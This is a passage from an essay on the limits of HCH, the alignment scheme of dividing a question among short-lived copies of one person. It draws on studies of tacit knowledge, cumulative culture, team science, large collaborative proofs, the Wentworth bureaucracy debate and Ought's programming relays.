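Often the teachers didn't know which details mattered. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) with Collins gives an example. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (opposition to changes in current) stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, often without knowing why this mattered.

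The opposite mistake also happened when one laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory could not make the electrodes and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, a British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

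Many of the laboratories were competing, so tacit knowledge wasn't the only obstacle. Some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article never contains enough for someone else to repeat the work. Collins also mentioned an American group that was trying to follow a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, but had begun by telephoning the authors. He didn't claim that building the laser from text was impossible, and he thought that a new experimental field suited his argument unusually well.

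Secrecy can't explain the cases in which the teachers didn't understand the machine. But the long wire also shows that some knowledge is tacit only until somebody finds the cause, after which the instruction "keep the wire short" is enough.

Other skills are harder to put into words. Western physicists took twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, blames the delay partly on missing tacit knowledge. The Russians hung the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat and couldn't describe exactly how to do it. The repeat measurements succeeded only after physicists from Glasgow and Moscow visited each other.

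### What copies already share

Consultants can't visit one another. In weak HCH they exchange only text, and most of what reaches the top has passed through several people who didn't do the work themselves. In the laser study, such intermediaries couldn't pass on the skill. Strong HCH allows something like a telephone call, because a consultant can go back to the copy who did the work. That copy will answer honestly, but neither of them may realise that a detail such as the length of the wire in the laser is worth mentioning.

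The comparison fails in one important respect. Collins's physicists were strangers with different training, but the consultants are all copies of Hugh, so if he can build a laser, they can too. Collins argued that even algebra depends on unwritten rules, such as that x means the same in chalk as in ink. Hugh never has to explain these rules to a copy of himself. He can write "this looks like the trick from last year's exam", and the copy will know which trick he means and how it felt to use it.

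The tree keeps all the tacit knowledge that its human starts with, as long as the consultants can use it, but they may not be able to. Christiano expected that designers would have to restrict what each person can read, because unusual inputs might lead them to behave badly. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he noted that this restriction would remove know-how that people can use only when they have a lot of information in front of them. For example, a doctor who can spot a tumour on a scan may be unable to help if given only a one-sentence description of it.

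The consultants don't share any skill that one of them develops during the day. A tree made of copies of Ramanujan as he was in 1913 would start with his gift for formulas and his mistakes about primes. The real Ramanujan learned enough to avoid such mistakes over a few years of working with Hardy, but each copy would have only a day and nobody more knowledgeable to learn from.

The copies would also lack a community. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, describes Collins's view that much tacit knowledge belongs to a society and not to any one person in it. Each copy of Hugh brings what Hugh absorbed from his own society, but copies that disappear after a day can't easily develop shared habits of their own.

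How much this matters depends on the subject. Collins believed his argument applied to theory as well as to experiments, but he had studied only experimenters, and surveys at the time suggested that theorists learned mostly from formal publications. He replied that people may not notice where their tacit knowledge comes from. In mathematics, at least, writing can teach a great deal. As a schoolboy, Ramanujan borrowed a book of formulas and enjoyed verifying them himself, and he had no university training in mathematics before he wrote to Hardy. But he had about ten years to practise, which a short-lived consultant doesn't have.

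## Knowledge that takes longer than a life to learn

In *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis*, a short story by Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, a king's son is dying and the alchemists' guild refuses to send its best members to save him. A lesser member tells the king's messenger that the great alchemists spend almost their whole lives learning what earlier alchemists knew and can add something new only in their last hours, so a few weeks at the palace would set the work back by generations.

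The alchemist uses an imaginary version of architecture to explain the problem. In it, a working life lasts 70 years, students learn ten times as fast as masters discover, and nobody can discover anything before learning everything already known. The first architect has nothing to read and makes 70 years' worth of discoveries. The second reads for seven years and works for 63, bringing the total to 133 years' worth.

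| Architect | Years of learning | Time left for research | Knowledge left behind (years of research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 70 years | 70 |
| 2nd | 7 | 63 years | 133 |
| 3rd | 13.3 | 56.7 years | 189.7 |
| 10th | 42.9 | 27.1 years | 455.9 |
| 50th | 69.6 | 5 months | 696.4 |
| 100th | Almost 70 | Less than a day | 699.98 |

(The story's total of 200 years for the third architect is an arithmetic error.) After n architects, the total is 700(1 − 0.9ⁿ) years, which approaches 700 but never reaches it. At 700, a student would need all 70 years to catch up.

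The guild tries to make the craft faster to teach. An editor who rewrites the masters' notes so that students learn twenty times as fast as masters discover would raise the ceiling to 1,400. But editors can only rewrite what they understand, so their lifespans limit them too. The guild therefore also trains teachers, and teachers of teachers, until all of them can do useful work only in their last days.

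The messenger objects that real architecture isn't like this, because people can improve windows without knowing everything about walls, and different people can study each. The alchemist agrees, and says the ceiling applies only to an art so unified that nobody can learn or advance one part without the rest.

If physics were such an art, progress in Hugh's tree would stop at ten days' worth of discoveries, because each consultant lives for one day and learning is again ten times faster than discovery. This limit would hold even though cousin_it's tree contains 3 million years of labour. The line of copies in Rafael Harth's model stops progressing for a similar reason when each reader can absorb only a fixed amount. To get past this limit, the consultants have to make knowledge much quicker to learn or divide it up.

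### A ceiling that more people hardly raise

Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, turned the same idea into two mathematical models. The first adapts a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which each of N people copies the most skilled member of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, typically by an amount α, but their quality varies by an amount that depends on β. The more people try, the likelier it is that somebody does better than the original by luck. Average skill, z, changes in each generation by

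Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

If the result is positive, skill keeps growing for ever. Mesoudi replaced the fixed loss α with αz, so that people lose more when there is more to learn. Growth then stops at

z_max = (β/α)(0.577 + ln N).

With Mesoudi's illustrative values (N = 100, α = 0.2 and β = 0.05), the ceiling is about 1.3. Using the 1.1 billion people of cousin_it's tree instead, eleven million times as many, raises the ceiling only about fourfold, to about 5.4. Reducing α to a quarter of its value has much the same effect.

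The second model follows individuals up a ladder of ideas. Each rung has 100 possible ideas, of which about half are worthless and a few are very good, and nobody can reach a rung without the one below. A person has λ units of effort to spend in a lifetime. Copying an idea costs c_s units, and each attempt at a new one costs c_i. Someone who has copied s ideas has λ − s × c_s units left and needs c_i of them to try something new, so the ladder ends at about

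s_max = (λ − c_i)/c_s.

With 1,000 units of effort, where an attempt takes 10 and a copy takes 5, that is 198 rungs. A bigger population finds better ideas for each rung, but adding people stopped helping at about 100 when everyone copied the best available idea on every rung, and at about 1,000 when everyone copied all the ideas of the single most successful person. Copying one person also brought in that person's weak ideas, which later generations could not replace because the rungs above depended on them. A consultant who accepts a whole report from one copy runs the same risk.

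Mesoudi also tried making ideas easier to learn as knowledge grew, as might happen when people invent better instruments or the printing press. Progress sped up for a while and looked exponential, but still levelled off because each idea always took some effort to learn. So a long period of accelerating progress doesn't rule out a ceiling.

The models assume that people learn ideas in roughly the order in which history produced them. Mathematics fits this fairly well. Between the ages of five and seven, British pupils learn arithmetic that is about 4,000 years old. They learn calculus at 16 to 18 and measure theory, which dates from around 1900, at 22 at the earliest. But Mesoudi acknowledged that the models contain only one line of knowledge, whereas real cultures have many and often make discoveries by combining them. Nobody in the models can specialise, so they show what happens when people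 can't divide a subject among themselves, but leave open whether real people can.

Suppose a consultant has T = 8 hours and each unit of knowledge takes L = 15 minutes to learn. Nobody can know more than T/L = 32 units, and progress stops there if new work requires all of them. Lessons that cut L to five minutes raise the limit to 96. Alternatively, ten people can specialise, with L still at 15 minutes. If they all need the same eight units to understand one another, each has time to learn 24 more that the others don't, and together they know 8 + 240 = 248.

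Somebody has to combine what the specialists find. If a summary of one specialist's results takes half an hour to read, a coordinator who does nothing else can read 16 in an eight-hour day. A field with 1,000 specialists then needs three layers of coordinators, and the one at the top reads summaries of summaries of summaries. This works only if each summary contains what the next reader needs.

### How inventors cope with the burden

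Real researchers seem to use both remedies and to study for longer. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, examined American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among people who got their first patent between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at that patent rose by 0.66 years a decade. People who patented alone became less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next, which Jones read as a rise in specialisation of about 6 per cent a decade. He got the ages by matching about 56,000 inventors to a public website of birthdays, and these inventors weren't a random sample.

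Great discoveries show the same delay. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones found that Nobel prize winners and famous inventors made their breakthroughs about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its start.

Inventors in most fields start at about the same age, although we might expect a later start in subjects that take longer to master. In 31 of the 36 fields that Jones compared, the average age at first patent was 29. Average team size varied much more, from 1.41 people for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs, and inventors whose patents built on a larger body of earlier patents worked in bigger teams and switched fields less. Jones argues that people avoid careers that require extra years of study for no extra income, so total training evens out across fields and people in deeper fields learn a narrower part of them.

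This is encouraging for the tree because it suggests that people can deal with a deeper subject by dividing it more finely, without anyone studying for longer. But every inventor in the data had decades of schooling and work to learn their part. Jones also argued that people with narrower expertise achieve less on their own. The microprocessor began as an idea of Ted Hoff's, which Stan Mazor helped to develop. Neither knew how to turn it into a working chip, and according to a history that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. A tree of Hughs would lack expertise like Faggin's unless someone could acquire it in a day.

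Rising age and team size could have other causes, such as cheaper travel or the way universities hire. The collapse of the Soviet Union gives better evidence because it created a natural experiment, in which Western mathematicians suddenly gained access to a large body of unfamiliar results. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016) reports that research teams grew most in the areas of mathematics where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest. An earlier version of the study, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, reports that Western scholars in those areas also increased their citations of Soviet work the most. Mathematicians don't need a shared laboratory, so expensive equipment can't explain the bigger teams.

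The essay *against the burden of knowledge* questions how heavy the burden is, because new theories often make old knowledge unnecessary. Medieval astronomers spent their lives mastering Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, but nobody needed it to improve on Copernicus. Software developers use computers without learning how to build them. The essay blames badly run academic institutions for researchers' ageing and narrower careers. A reader replied that students still learn Newton's mechanics, and that whoever replaces a theory usually has to master it first to show why the new one is better. Both are partly right, because a new theory can lower L for everyone who comes later but not for the person who has to find it.

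Old knowledge may also lose its value. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Case Against Experience as a Central Driver of Innovation* describes a study by Christopher Esposito of more than 56,000 inventors who had lost a co-inventor to an early death. Those who lost a colleague under 45 later produced 8 per cent fewer patents than those who lost one aged 45 to 59. Esposito concludes that younger colleagues bring fresher and more useful ideas, and that economists may overstate how much newcomers have to learn. The gap may also exist partly because a colleague of 35 would normally have had more years of joint work ahead than one of 58.

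Studies of recent science give conflicting evidence on whether researchers are becoming more specialised. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) examined nearly 48,000 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by about 37 per cent and papers came to cover a slightly narrower range of topics, but the range of topics in established researchers' earlier work hardly changed. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong et al., 2026) followed 775,000 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The average scientist published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, while individual roles within teams became narrower.

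One possible reason is that language models have made unfamiliar fields quicker to learn, as the guild's editors did for alchemy. But the scientists whose papers showed the most signs of AI writing already worked more broadly before 2023, and Nee and colleagues found no consistent break after 2022.

### Work that nobody could hold whole

Some large intellectual projects have succeeded even though most of the people working on them understood only a small part of the work. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions for a government that was introducing decimal measures. He took the idea of dividing the labour from Adam Smith's description of a pin factory.

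According to Charles Babbage, who described the project in 1832, five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people who knew mathematics well turned the formulas into starting numbers and laid out the sheets. Between 60 and 80 others filled in the sheets by adding and subtracting, and nine-tenths of them knew no other arithmetic.

The method of differences made this possible. The gaps between the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 are 7, 19 and 37. The gaps between those are 12 and 18, and the gap at the third level is always 6. A worker who receives the four numbers 1, 7, 12 and 6 can produce every cube without knowing what a cube is. The next cube is 1 + 7 = 8, the next gap is 7 + 12 = 19 and the next second-level gap is 12 + 6 = 18. The cube after that is 8 + 19 = 27. Logarithms don't follow such a rule exactly, but they come close enough over a short stretch, after which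 the planners supply new starting numbers.

Babbage reported that the workers who knew least usually made the fewest mistakes, so ignorance of the whole did no harm in routine work. But the mathematicians had to know which formulas would work, how many differences to use and how far each sheet could run before errors built up, which had taken them many years to learn. De Prony's office also caught errors by having two groups of workers compute the tables separately. In Hugh's tree, the second group would need to do a different calculation, because exact copies repeat each other's mistakes.

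Unlike tables, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups is not repetitive. A group is a set of operations that can follow one another and can each be undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians proved it in several hundred articles totaling more than 10,000 pages, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s. Very few people, if any, have read the whole proof in detail.

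Daniel Gorenstein did much of the splitting. In 1972 he set out a 16-step programme for the proof, when many specialists thought it was far off. He had worked on groups for about fifteen years by then, and he needed to know which cases a proof would have to cover, which methods might handle each case, and who was good at those methods. He also had to change the plan as others, especially Michael Aschbacher, found better methods.

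Even so, the experts lost track of part of the proof. Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one case rested on a long unpublished manuscript that turned out to be unfinished. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with about 1,200 pages of new work. By then the specialists were growing old, and some worried that nobody would understand the proof after they died. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had begun to rewrite it in a more orderly form, and the work continued after Gorenstein's death in 1992. The mathematicians rewriting the proof are real counterparts of the guild's editors, and they face the same difficulty, because only someone who understands the proof can simplify it.

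Proof checkers such as Lean remove the need to trust each contributor. In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao and about two dozen others took three weeks to check a new proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in Lean. They worked from a blueprint that divided the proof into small lemmas and showed which lemmas depended on which others. A volunteer could prove one lemma without understanding the rest of the proof. Tao and the blueprint's other writers knew where to divide the proof because they already had all of it.

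The Equational Theories Project, which Tao started in 2024, used the same tools to find new results. It examined whether each of 4,694 simple laws that an operation on two things might obey implies each of the others, which makes 4,694 × 4,693, or about 22 million, questions. One such question is whether an operation that gives the same result in either order must also give the same result however its inputs are grouped. Averaging shows that it need not. The order of two numbers doesn't affect their average, but averaging 0 with 0 and the result with 4 gives 2, whereas averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

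Here, splitting up the question took almost no insight once Tao had chosen it, because a computer could list the pairs. Contributors needed to understand only the laws they were working on, or to know how to write programs that settled many pairs at once. Computers settled all but a small fraction of the pairs within weeks. Some of the remaining cases needed new constructions, which experienced people took months to find. By April 2025 the contributors had settled all the original questions and checked the answers in Lean.

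A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement means what people think it means. If Hugh's copies wrote their mathematics in Lean, a false lemma could no longer spread up the tree unnoticed, and nobody would have to reread the proofs. Someone would still have to decide which lemmas to prove. For the tables, the classification and the blueprint, that plan came from someone with years of experience in the subject. The pairs of laws are an exception because the question was already divided into parts.

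### What a society has that a tree lacks

Whole societies also know far more than any of their members. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) describe a society as a "collective brain" and argue that people are inventive mainly because they share ideas across large networks and many generations. Exceptional individual minds matter much less in their account. Most inventions combine existing ideas, which is why several people often make the same discovery independently. Inherited tools also make individuals more capable. With written numbers and fractions, schoolchildren solve problems that the cleverest people in earlier societies could not have solved.

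This view seems to favour a tree of a billion people, but Henrich and Muthukrishna think other things matter besides size, including diversity in knowledge and in ways of thinking. They cite evidence that American counties produced more patents when immigrants made them more diverse, and that existing residents became more inventive too. Hugh's copies can read different pages during the day, but they all start with the same habits and blind spots.

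More connections between people aren't always better. In 1900 more than a third of cars made in the United States were electric. After Ford's Model T arrived in 1908, almost everyone turned to petrol, and Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that electric cars lost a century of development as a result. Partly separate groups can explore several approaches for longer. Weak HCH has this separation because its branches can't talk to each other. But the benefit is smaller than it would be among different people, because identical people with similar questions will often try the same approach.

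In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that teaching, writing and specialisation exist because people have limited time and can't copy what they know from one brain to another. Machines can copy what they have learned. Hugh's copies are in between, because they share what he knew at the start but not what each learns during the day. If Hugh already knows the eight shared units in the example above, no copy has to spend time learning them.

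The best way to specialise in a tree is to choose Hugh's education beforehand, and that works only once, since every copy gets the same education. A society can train a chip designer and a group theorist for twenty years each and let them work together for another twenty. Apprentices can pick up what their teachers never write down, as the laser laboratories did by visiting one another. Societies also run experiments, which often correct mistaken beliefs that everyone shares. A tree with pointers can have a library, but it gets new observations only if someone outside supplies them.

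The tree's clearest advantages are labour and cooperation. Rival laboratories withheld details of the laser from one another, whereas Hugh's copies have no careers to protect and no reason to hide a result. They can also do work that few scientists find worth their time, such as rewriting a proof so that others can learn it. Half the tree's labour would provide about 1.5 million years of such editing.

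The tree would also have ideal pupils to test lessons on. A thousand copies could each write a one-day lesson on curved spaces, and each lesson could go to a fresh copy with the same knowledge as the other readers. The lesson whose reader then solves the most problems is probably the best, and the next thousand copies can try to improve it. A school can't run this test repeatedly on the same pupil, because the pupil remembers the earlier lessons. This might reduce L a great deal for any idea that at least one copy can understand in a day, but if no copy can, nobody in the tree could write the lesson.

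## What failures of real organisations show

Real organisations already divide thinking work among people who each know only part of it, and they often do it badly. In a 2022 post, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and argued that it would fail for the same reasons. Wentworth describes the post as an uncharitable rant that puts intuitions up for debate, and warns that these are usually less kind than Wentworth's considered opinions.

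Wentworth argued that bureaucracies fail because coordination and good interfaces are scarce, even though most officials are decent people who want to help. An interface here is the boundary between two people's work and whatever they pass across it. Wentworth was replying to a possible defence of HCH, that bureaucracies fail because officials look after their own careers, whereas everyone in the tree wants to help.

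### Good splits are hard to find

*Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, an essay by Wentworth, describes a car dealership whose marketing staff advertise particular cars without the sales staff knowing which ones. When a customer rings about an advertised car, the salesperson is confused. This happens because the two groups sit apart and rarely talk, not because anyone is hoarding information. Even if marketing shared its list, someone would have to put it into a form that sales could use.

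A daily list would fix this once somebody noticed the problem. The problem is harder to fix when neither side knows what the other needs to hear. Wentworth's example is a business owner who asks a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the business needs. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a lawyer would usually get a much better contract, and points out that people have had this problem for centuries and still have no general solution, despite having plenty of money at stake.

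The comparison only partly fits Hugh's tree. Every copy of Hugh already knows what Hugh wants, so none of them has to explain it to a stranger. But none of them is a lawyer, and a copy who needs contract law has one day to learn it.

Wentworth accepts that some problems split well, as production lines show. But people may not be able to find a good split for every problem, and the tree must split each sub-problem in turn, so a single failure could spoil the answer. If 99 sub-problems in 100 split well and an answer depends on 1,000 of them, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 23,000. This overstates the risk for most research, since people who get stuck on one sub-problem often find a way round it, as Hugh's copies did when they worked out orbits by plain arithmetic.

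One commenter objected that companies obviously achieve things that individuals can't. Among start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, nearly all those that went on to sell or float for over $100 million had more than 100 employees. Wentworth answered that 100 people can always match what one person does in a month, because one of them can do the whole job while the others watch. HCH, however, needs the group to succeed when *nobody* does a large part of the job. Successful companies provide little evidence that this is possible, because their employees usually stay for months or years.

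Another commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people produce ten times as much as one. If that held for the 1.1 billion people in cousin_it's tree, together they would do as much as one person does in 33,000 days, or 91 years, rather than 3 million years. Nobody has tested the rule at anything near that scale, and the programmers, unlike the people in the tree, remembered what they had learned from one day to the next.

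### Simplifications that leak

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who had worked on engineering teams, gave another version of the argument in the comments. He wrote that ten people can design a better widget than any of them could alone, but that they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the design. Byrnes expects the project to collapse if they are replaced with 100 people who each have a tenth of the time.

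Suppose ten people each have 100 days and spend 30 of them learning about the others' work. That leaves 700 days for design. A hundred people with ten days each also have 1,000 days in total, but if each of them needs the same 30 days of explanation, their time runs out before they can start designing.

They need so much explanation because, as Byrnes put it, "all abstractions are leaky". An abstraction is a simplified description that lets people use something without knowing how it works, and it leaks when a detail it leaves out turns out to matter. In Byrnes's last job, the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the algorithm, but someone who knew only about lasers would have kept trying to improve the laser. Similarly, a problem with a chip could go away once somebody realised that the customer needed something slightly different.

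In another discussion, Byrnes compared a consultant to someone who presents a report at a meeting and then leaves. People who stay may say nothing for an hour, then speak up when a colleague suggests something they tried last week and know doesn't work. Byrnes thinks a single mind works in a similar way. A programmer can get by with the rule that Python programs run the same on Windows and on a Mac because exceptions, such as file locations, come to mind whenever a program contains one. A consultant who has been told only the rule is not reminded of the exceptions.

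In strong HCH, a consultant with a new idea could go back to 1,000 earlier copies and ask whether it conflicts with anything they found. If consultants did this for 1,000 ideas, at ten minutes a check, it would take 19 years of thought in total, which is well within the tree's capacity. But each earlier copy would have to understand the new idea well enough to see a conflict, and ten minutes isn't long enough for that if the idea involves curved spaces.

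Organisations do build complicated things out of separate parts. In the discussion *How to partition teams to move fast?*, one participant notes that early SpaceX divided ownership into structures, avionics, propulsion and launch. Another thinks that teams with such narrow interfaces are much less efficient but can do more work in parallel. That trade-off would suit a tree with labour to spare. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports a stronger claim by the researchers Miton and Jackson, that many technologies would never have evolved without ways of limiting what each person has to know. A car's simple controls, for example, let people drive without understanding the engine.

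However, somebody who understood engines had to design those controls. A split made too early, or just to save people from talking, can make matters worse. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the engineer Kellan Elliott-McCrea, who says that large teams adopt elaborate software designs hoping to avoid speaking to their colleagues. A decade of experience has shown that such designs make a system harder to reason about, including for people who have just joined, as every consultant in HCH has.

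### Messages that persuade

Even if consultants find good ways to split a question, the messages that travel furthest up the tree may not be true. Wentworth imagines someone far down the tree who ignores the question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive enough, each reader passes it on, whether or not it is correct.

The lowest level of cousin_it's tree has a billion people. Suppose one in a million of them sends up a false alarm, 1,000 in all. Eight people stand between each sender and the top. If each passes the message on half the time, about four of the alarms arrive. If each passes it on only a tenth of the time, the chance that even one arrives is about 1 in 100,000. Small differences in persuasiveness also compound over eight readers. A false message that each reader passes on 50 per cent of the time is about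 six times as likely to reach the top as a true one passed on 40 per cent of the time.

This example doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, because, as Wentworth points out, people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers without thinking about it, which makes their answers more convincing. Copies of Hugh may be worse than a mixed group at stopping such answers, because an argument that fools one Hugh will probably fool the other seven.

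Consultants could agree to ignore anything that doesn't answer the question they asked. That would stop the false alarms, but the consultants would also miss useful surprises, such as a copy's unrequested report of the derivative.

Testing claims against the world is a better defence. Joe Collman suggested a version of HCH in which the consultants work in a science laboratory and can run experiments on many of their sub-questions. Wentworth said that being able to run experiments would make the scheme look much more promising, but also believes that persuasive falsehoods do a lot of damage to our present civilisation. If so, the damage has limits, since the same civilisation got from calculus to general relativity. Selection for persuasive ideas slows science but doesn't stop it where observations can refute a popular idea. Persuasive errors could last much longer in economics or ethics,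 where observations seldom settle an argument.

### When everyone wants the same thing

Wei Dai, who is also sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth relied too much on the comparison with existing institutions. People in real organisations are expensive and have different interests, even when most of them are consciously trying to help. The consultants in HCH are copies of one person, so they have the same interests, and an infinite tree would in theory provide unlimited free labour.

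Dai's first point came from economics. Economists explain most waste in organisations by assuming that people want different things. For example, a supplier may hide a defect to get a better price, so the buyer has to pay for inspections and lawyers. If everyone had the same goals, most of these costs would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large firms exist, since people could work for one another as independent contractors. Dai allowed that the economists might be wrong, but asked why shared goals and free labour wouldn't be enough.

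Wentworth's answer was credit assignment, which means working out which contributions led to a success or failure. Economists usually treat this as an incentive problem, because people exaggerate their own part. Wentworth thinks information matters at least as much. Suppose Hugh has one question left, and the copies working on orbits and electricity each recommend their own subject. Both want the tree to succeed, but neither knows what the other's work is worth, and Hugh knows less about both subjects than either of them does.

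Another commenter described how a price can supply this kind of information even among friends. During the Covid pandemic, the commenter's household spent hours each week negotiating what people could do. The housemates then replaced their rules with a charge of $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. Although they already trusted one another to be honest, the charge saved them a great deal of argument because nobody had to work out what an outing was worth to somebody else.

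Dai agreed that finding out other people's costs takes a lot of work, but replied that this is no great problem when labour is free. Wentworth then pointed to start-ups with about 20 employees. In most of those where Wentworth had worked, people weren't trying to claim undue credit but still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

This is good evidence that decent behaviour isn't enough. It is weaker evidence about copies, because the employees had different knowledge and habits, and the companies couldn't add staff for free. Wentworth did argue that if extra coordinators helped a lot, companies would spend much more of their budgets on them, but also mentioned that they might not, because managers don't want to hire rivals. Every coordinator in Hugh's tree is a copy of Hugh, so if he is bad at judging what other people's work is worth, any added coordinators will be too.

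Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, listed further differences between trees and bureaucracies. A company that gives a million employees a 100-hour course on working together uses 100 million hours, while Hugh can take the course once, before anyone copies him. The tree can therefore use much more elaborate procedures than any company. Shah also didn't expect governments and the public to impose rules on the tree, as they do on large organisations. And a tree of 10³⁰ people might use methods that no human organisation could.

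Wentworth accepted the point about training, but said that if so much depends on training, supporters should make it central to their proposals and test it on people now. He thought an experiment in which people passed programming problems from one to the next had already gone badly. He found the point about size less convincing, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if a bigger group of short-lived people does at least slightly better than a smaller one.

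Shah and Wentworth disagreed less when each imagined a group of copies of himself. Shah thought a coalition of Shahs would do far better than one Shah, as long as they had time to get used to a procedure and improve it. Wentworth thought a small team of Wentworths would also do far better than one, but he expected the copies to refuse to work as a bureaucracy and instead form small in-person teams, write on shared forums and offer rewards for solving problems. He was wary of this picture because most people probably believe that a society of themselves would avoid the usual mistakes, and most are probably wrong.

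Wentworth called copying people a possible "game changer". The imagined teams differ from HCH mainly in that their members stay together long enough to learn a subject and one another's work. The bureaucracy argument is therefore largely an argument against short lifetimes.

### What extra labour can fix

Collman argued that the comparison shows at most that HCH is inefficient, and that nobody designed it to be efficient. The tree could spend more than 99 per cent of its effort on checking. The person at the top could pass the question on, without splitting or changing it, to a scientific community within the tree, where many teams would try different approaches, criticise one another, and fail more often than they succeeded.

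If 99 per cent of the labour goes on checking, the tree needs 100 times as many people to do the same amount of other work. When each consultant can ask ten questions, adding two levels to the tree provides the extra people.

Many complaints about organisations are about delay and repeated or abandoned work. The blog post *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026) takes its title from an old rule of thumb, though apenwarr knows of no theory behind it. Taken literally, the rule implies that nine layers of review would stretch an hour's work to 114,000 years. That would ruin a company, but waiting uses up none of a consultant's lifetime in HCH. Repeated explanations and abandoned attempts are also tolerable there. They matter more for a trained model, which has to imitate the tree with a reasonable amount of computation. Collman thought the bureaucracy argument was more plausible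 against practical methods such as iterated amplification.

Wentworth replied that some of these problems limit what the tree can do at all. If Hugh can't tell a real expert from a fraud with a good reputation, he probably can't tell who would be a good judge of experts, and asking copies of himself doesn't help. If he words the top question badly, everyone below may solve the wrong problem, as programmers often do even after their boss has explained the whole task. People in the tree also check only what somebody thinks to check. Wentworth complained that whenever defenders met a new problem, they said the humans could deal with it, without ever listing everything the humans would have to get right.

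Collman answered that the point of using humans is that nobody can write the list in advance. Collman was fairly confident that a carefully chosen team, put in Hugh's place and given a few weeks to consult the tree, would find whatever safeguards it needed. Wentworth thought that watching the tree at work couldn't justify this confidence, because people who don't know the right questions can't see that the tree has failed to ask those questions.

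Wentworth's reply is too strong for much of science. Someone could give Hugh's tree half of the archive of measurements and compare its predictions with the other half. If it predicted the wrong positions for the planets, the consultants would know they had missed something, even though nobody could have told them beforehand what it was. They could then put as much labour as they liked into finding it. The reply is much harder to answer for questions such as which economic policy to adopt, because the right answer may not be known for decades and a tree that has overlooked something important can return a confident report.

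The leaks that Byrnes described can limit what the tree can do even in physics. Extra labour can bring any two facts to the same reader, but no one-day consultant can learn twenty facts that each take a day. If a design depends on all twenty, the tree succeeds only if somebody finds a shorter way to state them.

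## Experiments with people passing work to one another

In autumn 2018, Ought asked volunteers to solve programming problems in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, then left the next player only a shared document of notes and the unfinished program. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need some mathematics and a working program. One player alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each problem.

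An easy one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A good first player might spend the ten minutes finding a rule. Let W(n, k) be the number of ways to write n using no number larger than k. Either k appears in the sum or it doesn't, so

W(n, k) = W(n − k, k) + W(n, k − 1).

The second player could turn this rule into a program without knowing what the rule was for. A third could run the program for n = 100 and subtract one, because 100 on its own doesn't count as a sum.

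The 103 programmers who took part in the relays worked for 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 problems they started. They spent an average of only 72 minutes on each problem, and some of the problems would have taken one person longer than that, so the result is better than it sounds. Most of the programmers tried only a few problems, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people.

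The failure of the longest chain is harder to excuse. Its 41 players spent nearly seven hours on a program to count "pandigital step numbers", which contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. One line of the program failed to record that a number's first digit had been used, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. A single test would have exposed it, because the program would have rejected 9876543210, the smallest pandigital step number. But a player with ten minutes to understand a long program may not have time to think of that test.

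Other chains did better. Players solved Prize Strings in three turns because each quickly built on what the last had done. Seven people made good progress on another problem without finishing it. Thirteen turns on a third problem produced an answer off by 0.00000001, which the website counts as wrong.

### What made a turn useful

One participant later described opening a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading it took the whole ten-minute turn. The same participant made the most progress when the notes named a small job that didn't require understanding the whole problem. For one puzzle about primes, the job was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which fitted into a single turn. Finding a bug was much harder to hand over this way, since it often requires understanding both the problem and the program.

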